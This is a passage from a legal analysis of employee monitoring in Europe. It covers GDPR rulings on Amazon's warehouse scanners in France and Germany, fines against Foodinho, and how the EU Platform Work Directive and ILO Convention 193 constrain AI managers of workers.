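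In the court's defence, its factors mostly influence employers long before a case reaches Strasbourg. Chatzinikolaou, though critical, credits them with reducing the ambiguity about which monitoring is acceptable. Under a version of proportionality called balancing as reasoning, judges must argue openly about which interest deserves priority in the circumstances instead of adding up advantages and disadvantages. Barański and Mirosławski defend this approach as well suited to employment, where the parties are unequal, and to Europe's varied labour markets. An employer who knows that a judge will ask for reasons has a motive to work them out before installing a monitoring system.

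That defence works best when reasons take some effort to produce. A language model can write a plausible justification for any kind of monitoring in seconds, even after the data has been collected. Judges will learn little from that justification unless it contains facts they can check, as they could check the supermarket's monthly losses. The López Ribalda dissenters proposed that a third party should verify the grounds before covert monitoring starts. This would be more valuable against an AI agent than it was against a shop manager with a few hidden cameras.

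## Measuring productivity minute by minute

A technician who complains to the data protection authority about the tracker in her van relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since 2018. Unlike a directive, it binds private employers directly. It covers any information about an identifiable person that software handles, including a record that a van stood still from 10:05 to 10:30 if the firm knows who was driving.

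An employer needs one of six lawful bases before it collects any data about workers. For measuring productivity, it usually relies on its legitimate interests. The interest must be real, the data must be necessary for it, and the workers' interests must not outweigh it. The employer must also state its purpose in advance and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. It may handle only the data its purpose requires (data minimisation), and must delete the data or remove anything that identifies the worker once the purpose no longer requires them (storage limitation).

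The employer must be able to prove that it follows the GDPR's data protection principles. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Collecting more data than necessary is a breach even if nobody uses the data. On this point, the GDPR is stricter than the European Court of Human Rights was in Gramaxo, the case about the tracker in a company car.

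### Why consent rarely counts

Consent is one of the six lawful bases, but a signed form may not be enough, because consent must be freely given and a worker can withdraw it at any time. In joint guidelines from 2020, Europe's data protection authorities warned that employees can seldom refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. In 2019, the Greek authority fined a PwC company €150,000, partly because it asked staff to consent to data processing that it would have carried out on other grounds anyway, giving them the false impression that they had a choice.

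Consent can be valid if employees face no penalty for refusing. The guidelines give the example of a film crew that wants to record in part of an office. Employees who do not want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

Consent is harder to judge if a technician agrees to share her location on her evenings off so that the lift firm's agent can offer her paid jobs nearby. She benefits from this, and German law treats a benefit to the employee as a sign that consent is freely given. But if nearly all the extra work goes to people who share their location, a technician who needs the money has little choice. The firm could avoid the problem by letting technicians type in a postcode when they want offers.

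### Amazon's scanners in France

In November 2019, CNIL, the French data protection authority, inspected two warehouses run by Amazon France Logistique. Workers there use handheld scanners on every item they store, pick or pack. The company used the scans to calculate how accurately and quickly each person worked and when they stopped. It told CNIL that it tracked 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions.

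On 27 December 2023 CNIL fined the company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists three indicators that it considered unlawful:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

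CNIL accepted that Amazon needed precise information to run its warehouses safely and deliver on time. But it objected that the company already had many other live indicators for those purposes, and that these three could require workers to justify even very short pauses. It therefore ruled that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests as the lawful basis for them.

CNIL also objected to Amazon storing all the data and indicators for 31 days, for both permanent and temporary workers. A supervisor who wants to help a struggling worker, or move someone to a busier task, can use live data. Weekly statistics for each worker would be enough for assessment and training. In setting the fine, CNIL took into account that the pressure on several thousand workers had given Amazon an advantage over its competitors.

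Amazon said it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement. But it announced that it would switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, SecurityWeek reported.

### What the appeal changed

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court held that all three indicators were lawful because they went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or health.

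The court examined when each indicator was triggered, and PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes its reasons at length. The speed signal applied to only one of four scanner tasks and was used to find storage errors, not to set a pace. Pauses of up to ten minutes did not trigger the idle-time signal, which did not govern statutory breaks. The latency signal covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

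On this last point, CNIL and the court seem to have understood the same software differently. By CNIL's description, a worker who stopped scanning for four minutes in the middle of the morning would appear in the records, but by the court's, she would appear only if she stopped just before or after a break. An indicator that covers every short pause, including trips to the toilet, comes close to constant supervision of a worker's body and is much harder to defend than one that covers only late returns from lunch.

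The court agreed with CNIL about storage. The burden of proof was on Amazon, which had not shown why it needed each indicator for 31 days for each of its purposes. The judges called this serious negligence. Amazon did not contest several other breaches, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly and its weak video system security.

One weakness in the court's method is that it tested the indicators, each fairly narrow, one at a time. CNIL had been more concerned about their combined effect, since a worker with a scanner is observed for the whole shift, however modest each indicator is. The storage limit deals with part of this by preventing a detailed history from building up, but it doesn't help a worker who feels watched now. An AI manager makes the combined effect more important because it can analyze all the indicators together and draw conclusions that no single one would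 support.

### The opposite result in Hannover

Amazon uses similar scanners at its warehouse in Winsen, in the German state of Lower Saxony. Lawyers on a podcast by DFN (2023), Germany's research and education network, explained that software links each step, such as putting a product on a particular shelf, to the worker's profile. The state's data protection commissioner, Barbara Thiel, prohibited Amazon from continuously collecting minute-by-minute data on the quantity and quality of each person's work.

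The administrative court in Hannover annulled her order on 9 February 2023. It accepted that Amazon needed the data to move workers when a bottleneck appeared, to decide who needed training, and to have an objective basis for feedback and personnel decisions. It acknowledged that constant measurement puts workers under pressure. But Amazon measured openly, the data concerned work and not private life, and the judges gave weight to the view that figures are fairer than a supervisor's impressions.

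In LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023), Thiel maintained that the pressure to perform and conform outweighed Amazon's economic interest. She and the court agreed that Germany needed clearer legislation on employee data. Her office later appealed, according to Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon*.

The authorities and courts in both countries all accepted some live tracking to run a warehouse, though Thiel's order ruled out tracking to the minute. They disagreed mainly about what happens to the data afterwards. The French court required Amazon to prove that it needed to keep each indicator for a month, and Amazon failed to do so. The Hannover court accepted evaluation and feedback as reasons for detailed individual data without requiring similar proof for each item. Thiel's order also made it harder for the court to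 reach the question of storage, because it prohibited the collection itself. The order was therefore likely to fail once the judges accepted that Amazon needed the data for even one good purpose. A narrower order about storage might have survived.

The Hannover ruling is also hard to reconcile with an April 2017 Federal Labour Court decision. An insurer had used software to record throughout the day how much work each claims handler completed and compare it with colleagues' averages. The court held that the constant pressure this created was a serious intrusion, which the insurer's wish to distribute work evenly did not justify. Weekly statistics like those used in France are therefore not necessarily legal in Germany, particularly if they come from continuous measurement and are used to compare individuals.

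### Keystrokes and screenshots

Three months later the same court decided a case about a web developer. His employer had told staff that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems. It then installed a keylogger on his work computer, a program that recorded every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. When the employer confronted him, he admitted working on a computer game and handling some emails for his father's company, mostly during breaks. The employer dismissed him without notice.

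The Federal Labour Court ruled that the employer could not rely on the recordings. Covert monitoring of this kind requires a suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty, based on specific facts, and the employer had none. The conduct the developer had admitted did not justify dismissal without a prior warning.

German courts may still admit unlawfully obtained data despite this decision. In 2023 the same court allowed an employer to use footage from an openly installed camera to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the surveillance did not fully comply with data protection law. A technician who is dismissed over an agent's data might therefore win a complaint to the authority and still lose her job.

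In December 2024, CNIL fined a property company €40,000 over its open monitoring of office staff. The company had installed software on some employees' computers to record their hours and measure their productivity. If an employee did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of three to 15 minutes, the software counted the time as inactivity, and the company could deduct it from pay unless the employee justified it or made it up. The software also took regular screenshots and rated websites as productive or unproductive. Two cameras filmed the staff continuously with sound.

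The software could not count working hours reliably, because people don't touch the keyboard while they are on the phone or in a meeting. The company therefore could not justify it as a time record. The screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. CNIL also found that the company had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before any monitoring likely to put people's rights at high risk.

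Small employers can expect such cases. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring among the main subjects of its 2025 sanctions. CNIL imposed 67 of that year's 83 sanctions under a simplified procedure that caps fines at €20,000.

### Couriers followed after work

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, has received two large fines from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The authority fined it €2.6 million in 2021 for the way its software rated about 19,000 couriers and assigned their work. The company had not adequately explained the system or checked that its ratings were accurate and fair.

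The second investigation began after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in 2022. Foodinho had sent his account a standard message saying it was deactivating him for failing to comply with its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €5 million over its treatment of more than 35,000 couriers.

The investigators found that the app sent couriers' locations to outside companies without the couriers' knowledge. It did so even when they were not working, if the app was running in the background, and until August 2023 even when the app was closed. The authority also prohibited Foodinho from using facial recognition to check couriers' identity. It ordered the company to show couriers when the app was using GPS and to turn GPS off when the app was in the background.

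Live location tracking during a delivery shows the customer and the restaurant where the food is. That purpose ends when the courier finishes work for the day, so tracking after that is unnecessary, whatever its level of detail or storage period. Unlike the French and German courts, the Garante did not have to weigh efficiency against privacy on this point. Collecting location data outside working hours is therefore the clearest breach in these cases and the easiest for an employer to avoid.

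### What constant measurement does to workers

The Hannover judges and Thiel disagreed about how much weight to give the pressure that measurement puts on workers, which is partly an empirical question. Eurofound has linked algorithmic performance monitoring to strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family life. But it compared monitored employees with unmonitored ones, so, like the trade unions' analysis of management software, its finding does not show that the software causes these problems.

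Experiments can deal with that problem. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples, totalling 23,461 people, from laboratory experiments and workplaces. On average, electronic monitoring did not improve performance, and it slightly increased stress. The correlation with stress was 0.11, so monitoring accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Stress increased whatever form the monitoring took, although workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) found almost the same figures for performance and stress in a separate analysis of 70 samples.

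An average effect this small does not support the claim that all monitoring makes people ill. It is also weak evidence about the most intensive monitoring, because many of the experiments gave volunteers a short task with no job at stake. The result for performance may matter more in court. A measure that does not achieve its aim cannot be necessary for it, so an employer who monitors workers to make them more productive should have to show that the monitoring does so in its own workplace. This argument would have had little force against Amazon, which claimed to use the scanners mainly to manage goods.

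Evidence from warehouses is more dramatic and harder to interpret. Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 American states for *Pain Points* (2023). They found that 41% said they had been injured at work, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Amazon replied that this was a social media survey by groups with an ulterior motive.

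The company's criticism of the method was fair, because people in pain are more likely to answer such a survey. The study also cannot separate the effect of measurement from that of lifting boxes quickly for ten hours. Interviews would not settle this either. Workers can describe how an alert changes their behaviour, for example by making them put off going to the toilet, but a few dozen accounts cannot show how common that is or how much harm it does.

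### Idle time at the lift firm

The lift firm's agent could calculate each technician's idle time to the nearest half-minute from the van positions. The ten-minute threshold for alerts that the French ruling might seem to permit suits a job in which a worker scans items one after another and ten minutes without a scan is unusual. It doesn't suit a two-hour lift repair, during which a technician may spend ten minutes on the phone to a supplier or reading a wiring diagram.

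Idle time is also a poor measure of a technician's diligence, because the agent hands out the work. Suppose it gives one technician six hours of repairs in an eight-hour day, and gives another, whose district has fewer lifts, four and a half hours. If both spend an hour and a half driving, the first is idle for half an hour and the second for two hours, even though she did all the work the agent assigned her. The GDPR requires data to be adequate and relevant for their purpose, and idle-time figures are neither if the firm uses them to judge her diligence.

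They would help the firm decide whether it has too many technicians in one district. A weekly total per district, without names, is enough for that, but with 12 technicians the firm would have to make sure that no district's total described just one person.

A set of records that would probably satisfy a French or German authority could look like this:

| Purpose | What the agent collects | How long it keeps it |
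|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest free technician | One position per van when an urgent call comes in | Until it has assigned the job |
| Tell the customer when help will arrive | One van's position during one journey | Until the van arrives |
| Check on a technician working alone in a lift shaft | Whether she has answered a safety check | Until she has answered or help has reached her |
| Plan training | Weekly totals per technician, by type of repair | Until the next appraisal |
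| Bill customers and document repairs | Start and end of each job | As long as accounting and safety rules require |
| Record working hours | Start and end of work and breaks | As long as national law requires, which is four years in Spain |

The agent would still know a great deal during the day, but very little of it would last until evening.

On standby nights the agent does not need the technician's location before a call, because she has to reply within ten minutes and can say where she is then. Tracking her van from 18:00 would repeat Foodinho's mistake for very little gain.

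Deleting the positions is not enough to remove the idle-time data. The firm has to keep each job's start and end times for its invoices, and an agent with access to those times can reconstruct every gap in a technician's year in seconds. A human manager could do the same, but it would take her days and she would rarely bother. The firm therefore has to limit both how long it keeps the positions and what the agent may do with billing records. Reusing those records to rank technicians would conflict with the purpose for which the firm collected them.

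The agent's notes cause a similar problem. Language-model agents often write summaries to a memory file so they can continue their work the next day. If the agent deletes a week of position data but keeps a note that one technician is slow after lunch, the firm still holds personal data about her, in a form that is harder to check and may be wrong. The same storage limits apply to the note. If the agent runs on another company's language model, that company may also keep copies of the data, so the firm's contract must ensure that they are deleted on time.

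## What the platform work rules require

Under the GDPR, a firm can argue that it needs to track its workers, and a court may agree, as the French and German courts partly did with Amazon. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bans companies that organise work through apps from handling some kinds of data at all, however useful the data would be. It also makes it easier for people who work through apps to prove that they are employees, and requires platforms to explain how their software judges them.

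### Which companies and which workers

The directive applies to digital labour platforms, which it defines by four features. A platform provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly by electronic means such as an app. Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of the service, and the platform uses automated systems to monitor those people or to make or support decisions about them.

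This definition covers food delivery, ride-hailing, and sites that pay people to label images at home. It excludes sites that only display advertisements, because they play no real part in matching workers with customers. It also excludes holiday rentals and second-hand marketplaces. The rules apply wherever the company is based, as long as people do the work in the EU. A courier whose contract is with a subcontractor must get the same protection as one who deals with the platform directly.

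The lift-repair firm is a borderline case. If customers report faults through an app and an AI agent chooses the technician, the firm seems to have all four features. The directive's preamble distinguishes platforms from traditional services such as taxi dispatch by their use of automated systems, which the lift firm now has. Still, a firm with 12 permanent employees is very different from the companies lawmakers had in mind, and a court might find that it sells repairs rather than organising other people's work.

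The rules on data and transparency protect everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed, but the rules on health and consultation protect only employees and people whom a court or authority deems to be employees.

### The presumption of employment

Most platforms sign people up as self-employed. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers has the wrong status. They point out that these workers lose the minimum wage and other protections as a result.

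A courier who thinks she is really an employee will find this hard to prove, because the best evidence is in the platform's software. Article 5 of the directive therefore shifts the burden of proof. Once the courier, or in many countries her union, starts proceedings and shows facts that indicate direction and control, the court must presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The court can also order the platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information.

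The courier might show that the app set the price of each delivery, chose her route, and logged her off for half an hour after she declined three orders. The platform might reply that she could send a friend in her place, or that she worked for two rivals in the same week. Whether that reply is enough depends on national law.

The presumption doesn't change a worker's status until someone brings proceedings, although national authorities must act when they suspect that the status is wrong. It doesn't apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a member state extends it to them. It covers only the period from 2 December 2026, so courts will judge earlier periods under the old rules.

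The main weakness of the presumption of employment is that each country decides which facts indicate direction and control, taking account of the Court of Justice's rulings. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five criteria, any two of which would have triggered the presumption. Without that list, a platform using the same app with the same settings may count as an employer in one member state but not in another.

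A courier who wins a claim to employee status gets the ordinary rights of an employee, including those under the Working Time Directive. The Platform Work Directive has no rule on waiting time, but its preamble refers to the Court of Justice's standby rulings. Those rulings would determine whether the time she spends logged in without an order counts as work or rest.

### Data that platforms may not use

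Article 7 contains six bans, which protect the self-employed as well as employees and apply from the start of recruitment. They cover any automated system that takes or supports decisions affecting these workers, so a platform cannot avoid them by limiting its AI manager to recommendations. The preamble says platforms should not rely on workers' consent.

Article 7 bars platforms from processing any data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Older software that matches couriers with orders could comply easily because it didn't need such data. Compliance is harder for a language model that talks to workers. If a courier writes that she is in tears and can't finish her shift, the agent has to read the message to answer it, and on a strict interpretation that is already a breach. A court might distinguish between reading what a worker chooses to write and using it, but Article 7 makes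 no such exception. The platform would be safest if the agent passed the message to a person, kept no record of her mood and never considered it when assigning work.

Platforms may not process workers' private conversations, including those with colleagues and workers' representatives. The ban applies even to an AI agent that reads every message but reports only safety faults, because scanning a message counts as processing it under EU data protection law. The lift firm could have argued before the Strasbourg court that such an agent intrudes little, but a platform cannot use that argument. Platforms must also provide a channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives privately, and neither the company nor its AI manager may monitor it.

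A platform may not use personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or going on strike. An agent could breach this ban without being told to look for strikers. If its goal is to have enough couriers on Friday evening, it may compare a large number of requests for Friday off with the same couriers' complaints about pay and forecast a walkout.

The ban does not cover a system that penalizes strikers without predicting anything. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system because it reduced workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, whatever the reason, including sickness or a strike.

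Platforms also may not process data to infer sensitive traits, including ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership and sexual orientation. An agent may record that a courier is unavailable on Fridays from noon to three, but it breaks the rule if it infers from this that he is probably Muslim, even if he is. Language models readily draw such conclusions from names, routes and phrasing, so a platform needs to check its agent's notes. The ban also covers safety features that infer illness from a driver's slow replies, whereas a limit on her hours requires only a record of the time she works.

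The ban on biometrics prohibits a platform from identifying a worker by comparing her face or fingerprint with a database of many people. The platform may still compare her selfie with her own earlier photo, if the GDPR allows it. Lawmakers wanted platforms to be able to check identities because some account holders rent their accounts to minors or to migrants without the right to work.

Under the remaining ban, a platform may not collect any personal data about a person while they are "not offering or performing platform work". Data protection authorities enforce all six bans and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

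### When a courier is off work

The directive does not define when a courier is "offering" work, though it is clear when she is performing it. Suppose she sits on a bench at 15:00 with the app on, waiting for an order. The natural reading is that she is offering work, so the platform may collect data about her, but the GDPR still limits how much. To assign an order, the platform needs her position when the order arrives, not every 30 seconds before that. If she presses "pause", she is no longer offering work, and the platform must stop collecting data about her.

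Tracking a worker while she waits on a bench could weaken the platform's position in a dispute over pay. The platform can justify the tracking only by saying that she was offering work, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the wait was her free time. Both could be true, since a self-employed plumber can offer his services all day without being at anyone's disposal. But a log of her position every 30 seconds would be good evidence of how closely the platform controlled her while she waited.

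Now suppose she goes home at 23:00, forgets to log off and leaves the app open until 07:00. At the same rate, the platform collects 960 positions, all from her bedroom. It may collect all of them if the test is whether she is logged in, but none if the test is whether she is actually offering or doing work. The second reading fits the ban better, because someone who is asleep is not offering to deliver anything.

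The platform does not know at 23:01 that she has gone to bed. It could infer this from her silence and her phone's lack of movement, but only by collecting the data in question. A time limit would largely solve the problem. If the app asked after 15 minutes of inactivity whether she was still available, and logged her off when she did not answer, the platform would hold about 30 location records. Italy's data protection authority asked for something similar when it ordered Foodinho to turn off GPS while its app was in the background.

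The directive's wording leaves a gap for couriers who use several apps. It defines platform work as work organised through "a digital labour platform", which need not be the platform collecting the data. On a literal reading, a courier who has logged off from one company's app and is delivering for a rival is still performing platform work, so the first company could keep tracking her. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably read the ban on collecting data outside platform work as referring to work for the platform concerned. The GDPR would in any case require the first company to show why it needed the data.

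An AI manager might message 40 off-duty couriers at 21:00 to ask whether any of them can start at once. Article 7 does not forbid the message, but messaging software usually records who opened it, when, and who ignored it. If the article's ban on collecting data about people who are not offering work covers these records, the AI manager must not rank couriers by how quickly they respond at night, which would do much to protect their evenings.

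A literal reading would go too far, however. It would stop the platform from receiving a customer's rating an hour after the courier logged off, or an email from her about a missing payment. Courts will need to decide which data to allow. They could allow data about work she has already done and anything she chooses to send, and forbid data about what she does with her free time. The platform could then keep her "yes" to a message but not a record of when she opened it.

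### Explaining the system to workers

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in writing and in plain language which automated systems they use. For monitoring systems, the notice must cover what data the system collects, why, and who receives it. For decision-making systems, it must cover the main parameters, their relative importance, and the grounds on which the platform suspends accounts or refuses payment.

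A platform that scores couriers by formula can state how much each factor matters, for example 50% for distance, 30% for acceptance rate and 20% for customer ratings. A language model that reads couriers' histories and picks one has no such fixed percentages, and may give different reasons for two similar decisions. The platform can list the information the model receives and the instructions it follows, but it cannot honestly say how much each factor matters. The simplest way to comply would be to choose couriers with a fixed formula and use the model only to communicate with them.

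Platforms must give workers a short version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Applicants must get it before the selection procedure begins. An agent on a platform therefore could not tighten the rules after watching a worker on camera, as Luna did in San Francisco, unless the platform told workers before the change took effect.

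Workers can also take their ratings to another platform, which may do more for their autonomy than any notice. A courier with 3,000 good reviews on one app depends on it less if a rival can simply import them, although the rival does not have to give them any weight.

### Undue pressure and consultation

Under Article 12, platforms must assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including psychological strain, and take preventive measures. They may not use the systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers". The directive does not define undue pressure. Its preamble mentions closer monitoring, a faster pace, shorter gaps between tasks, and work that spreads beyond normal hours.

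This rule could cover conduct that working-time law does not. If an agent sends a courier 20 optional offers every evening, each with a 30-second countdown, she is not working while she ignores them, but she may still be under undue pressure. A court could also consider a platform's systems together, whereas the French court examined Amazon's scanner indicators one at a time.

A platform can meet its duty to assess psychological risks without breaking the ban on data about workers' emotions if it uses anonymous questionnaires and figures on hours, offers and refusals, and keeps its software from judging how any individual feels.

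Article 12 has weaker backing than the data rules. The GDPR's maximum fines apply only to breaches of Articles 7 to 11, so each member state sets its own penalties for undue pressure. Article 12 also protects only employees. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. That looks like undue pressure, but a driver who is genuinely self-employed could not invoke the rule.

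Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce an automated system or substantially change its use. Consultation requires a real exchange of views but gives the representatives no veto. They may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. In the directive, "workers" means employees, so a company with thousands of self-employed couriers may fall below that number. If there are no representatives, the platform must inform the workers directly in writing.

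It is unclear when a software update becomes a substantial change. Giving the agent power over the rota surely counts as one, while correcting a fault in the map surely does not. Replacing the underlying model lies between the two, because the agent may keep its name and instructions, as Luna apparently did, yet judge people differently. Platforms would be wise to test the new model on past cases and to consult if its decisions differ from the old model's.

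### How control affects rights

The more an agent directs a worker, the easier it is for her to establish that she is an employee, and the more rights she gets:

| Right | Employee | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data, including off work | Yes | Yes |
| Information about automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Private channel to other workers | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight and review of decisions | Yes | Mostly |
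| Protection from undue pressure | Yes | No |
| Consultation of representatives on new systems | Yes | No |
| Daily rest and weekly limit on hours | Yes | No |

This makes sense for a worker who really is independent. Someone who sets her own prices, chooses her customers and can ignore the app for a month does not need the law to guarantee her time off. Platforms that loosen control to avoid the presumption may also benefit workers.

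A platform can pressure workers without giving them direct instructions. For example, it could stop assigning shifts and instead offer the best jobs to couriers who accept 95% of orders. Couriers could decline orders, but one who relies on the app to pay her rent will behave much as if she had to accept them. Under the directive's preamble, direction and control can include punitive measures and other forms of pressure as well as direct instructions, so a platform should not escape the presumption by replacing commands with incentives.

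Control will be harder to prove against an AI manager that persuades people one at a time. A bonus scheme is the same for everyone, and a courier can show it to a judge. An AI manager might remind one courier of her rent and tell another that his team is counting on him, without any written rule. Each message looks harmless alone, and the evidence of control is in the whole set of conversations. Only the platform holds that record, so the courts' power to order disclosure will matter a great deal.

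### Four countries out of 27

Only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, EUobserver). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) of the Hungarian news site 444. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three and left out Lithuania, perhaps because its law came too late for them to include.

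Haász adds that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia met parts of the directive. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission's usual next step is a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to reply. If a country still does nothing, the Court of Justice can fine it, though none of the money goes to couriers. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers, and Spain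 €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day over one on work-life balance. The Commission estimates that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions because platform workers have the wrong status, so these fines are much less than the potential losses.

A courier in Berlin or Paris normally cannot rely on the directive alone against a private platform. One of her three other routes is to ask a national judge to interpret existing law in light of the directive, which may mean giving more weight to control through software. The judge cannot, however, shift the burden of proof if national law clearly places it on the courier.

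The GDPR is the strongest of the three because it already binds platforms in every member state. Italy fined Foodinho under it for tracking couriers after work. A courier whose app tracks her overnight can complain to her data protection authority without waiting for her parliament to pass a new law.

The courier could also claim damages from the state. In Francovich (1991), the Court of Justice held that people can do this when a government fails to carry out a directive meant to give them definite rights and they suffer a loss as a result. She would have to show that she would have won employee status under the presumption, which is difficult when the directive leaves the presumption's details to the state that failed to act.

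### Objections from platforms and unions

The EU directive's presumption of employment is not automatic, and a platform whose workers are independent can rebut it. Platforms' main objection, that such a presumption threatens their business model, is therefore only partly right about the directive. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* reports that employers made this argument in 2026 during talks on a global treaty for platform work, where they opposed rules that would automatically turn contractors into employees.

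The concern about flexibility is more serious. The directive's preamble acknowledges that most people who do platform work have another job or source of income, and many of them want to log in when it suits them. If a platform has to pay for waiting time, it has a reason to limit how many people can log in, as some apps did in New York. Employment law does not require fixed shifts, so a platform could employ people and still let them choose their hours. But it would lose money whenever demand was low, and some people would probably be unable to log in.

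Unions want the directive to go further. In October 2026, fourteen delivery workers' unions in Greece asked for stronger protections in the national law (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*). EUobserver reported union warnings that some countries plan to use the directive to weaken existing labour laws. The directive states that it is not a valid ground for reducing platform workers' current protection. That helps in court, but a government can give another reason for the same cut.

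The case for leaving things as they are is weak, judging by the evidence from France. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned under €4 an hour after paying their own costs, roughly a third of the legal minimum. At that pay, the freedom to log off at any time is of little use because workers cannot afford to stop working.

### The global convention

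The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. It adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to the website Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and 14 others abstained, including those of Britain, India, Japan, Canada and Australia. The treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, comes into force a year after two countries ratify it and binds only countries that ratify it.

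The ILO's Convention No. 193 covers all platform workers, whatever their employment status, but it is much looser than the EU directive. Negotiators considered a presumption of employment but did not adopt one (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). States must instead ensure correct classification, "guided mainly by the facts". Labour Review regards this as a defeat for workers because an earlier draft said "primarily", and because employers also secured the words "among other elements", which platforms could exploit. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026), Valerio De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the talks, reads the same words as leaving room for national presumptions. He is probably right, but the text does not oblige states to adopt one.

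The convention requires states to make platforms tell workers, before they start, that software monitors them or makes decisions about them, and how far this affects their conditions and access to work. Platforms must use such systems responsibly and in keeping with fundamental rights at work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of important decisions that harm them, and for a review of suspensions and unpaid sums, with "appropriate human involvement". Platforms may use personal data only for the legitimate purpose they collected it for. The convention does not list forbidden data or ban tracking people when they are off work. De Stefano argues that platforms could not use data to identify union organisers, because that would violate freedom of association.

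The convention has no article on waiting time, and Ruwan Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, acknowledges that it does not directly address pay for it. By his account, unpaid time can reach 40% of effective working time. At 40%, a courier who earns €12 for each hour of deliveries would make €7.20 for each hour logged in.

In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe uses two older ILO conventions on working hours to fill the gap. They define hours of work as time at the employer's disposal, and the ILO's expert committee holds that employees must be paid for that time. The argument is sound for couriers who are employees in countries that have ratified those conventions. It helps self-employed couriers much less, because Convention 193 requires states only to consider whether self-employed workers should get a minimum wage.

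## Decisions that need a human

The ILO convention leaves each country to work out what counts as "appropriate human involvement" in a review. The European Union's Platform Work Directive is more precise. It gives people four different jobs, which companies often run together under the phrase "human in the loop":

| Requirement | What a person does | Which decisions | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Takes the decision | Restricting, suspending or ending a contract or account, and anything equally harmful | Before it takes effect |
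| Override | Changes or cancels the system's decision | Any that significantly affects a worker | Whenever oversight reveals a problem |
| Human review | Reconsiders a decision and replies | Any that significantly affects a worker | When the worker asks |
| Evaluation | Studies how the system's decisions affect workers | All of them together | At least every two years |

A platform can satisfy one of these and fail another. It may employ someone with the power to override any decision who never reviews a case. Or a person may sign every suspension while nobody checks whether the system suspends one group of couriers more often than others.

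### From suspension to correction

If a delivery platform's agent concludes at 02:00 that a courier has been faking deliveries, it may collect the evidence and recommend suspending her, but Article 10 requires a human to make the decision. The article has no exception for emergencies or temporary measures, so the agent may not freeze her account even until the morning. This will be hard for platforms when safety is at stake, for example if a driver seems drunk, so they need someone on duty at night who can decide.

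Under Article 11, the platform must give the courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The same rule applies if it refuses to pay for work, changes her contractual status or alters another essential part of the relationship. For lesser decisions, she can ask for a spoken or written explanation and discuss the decision with a contact person, who must have the training and authority for the job.

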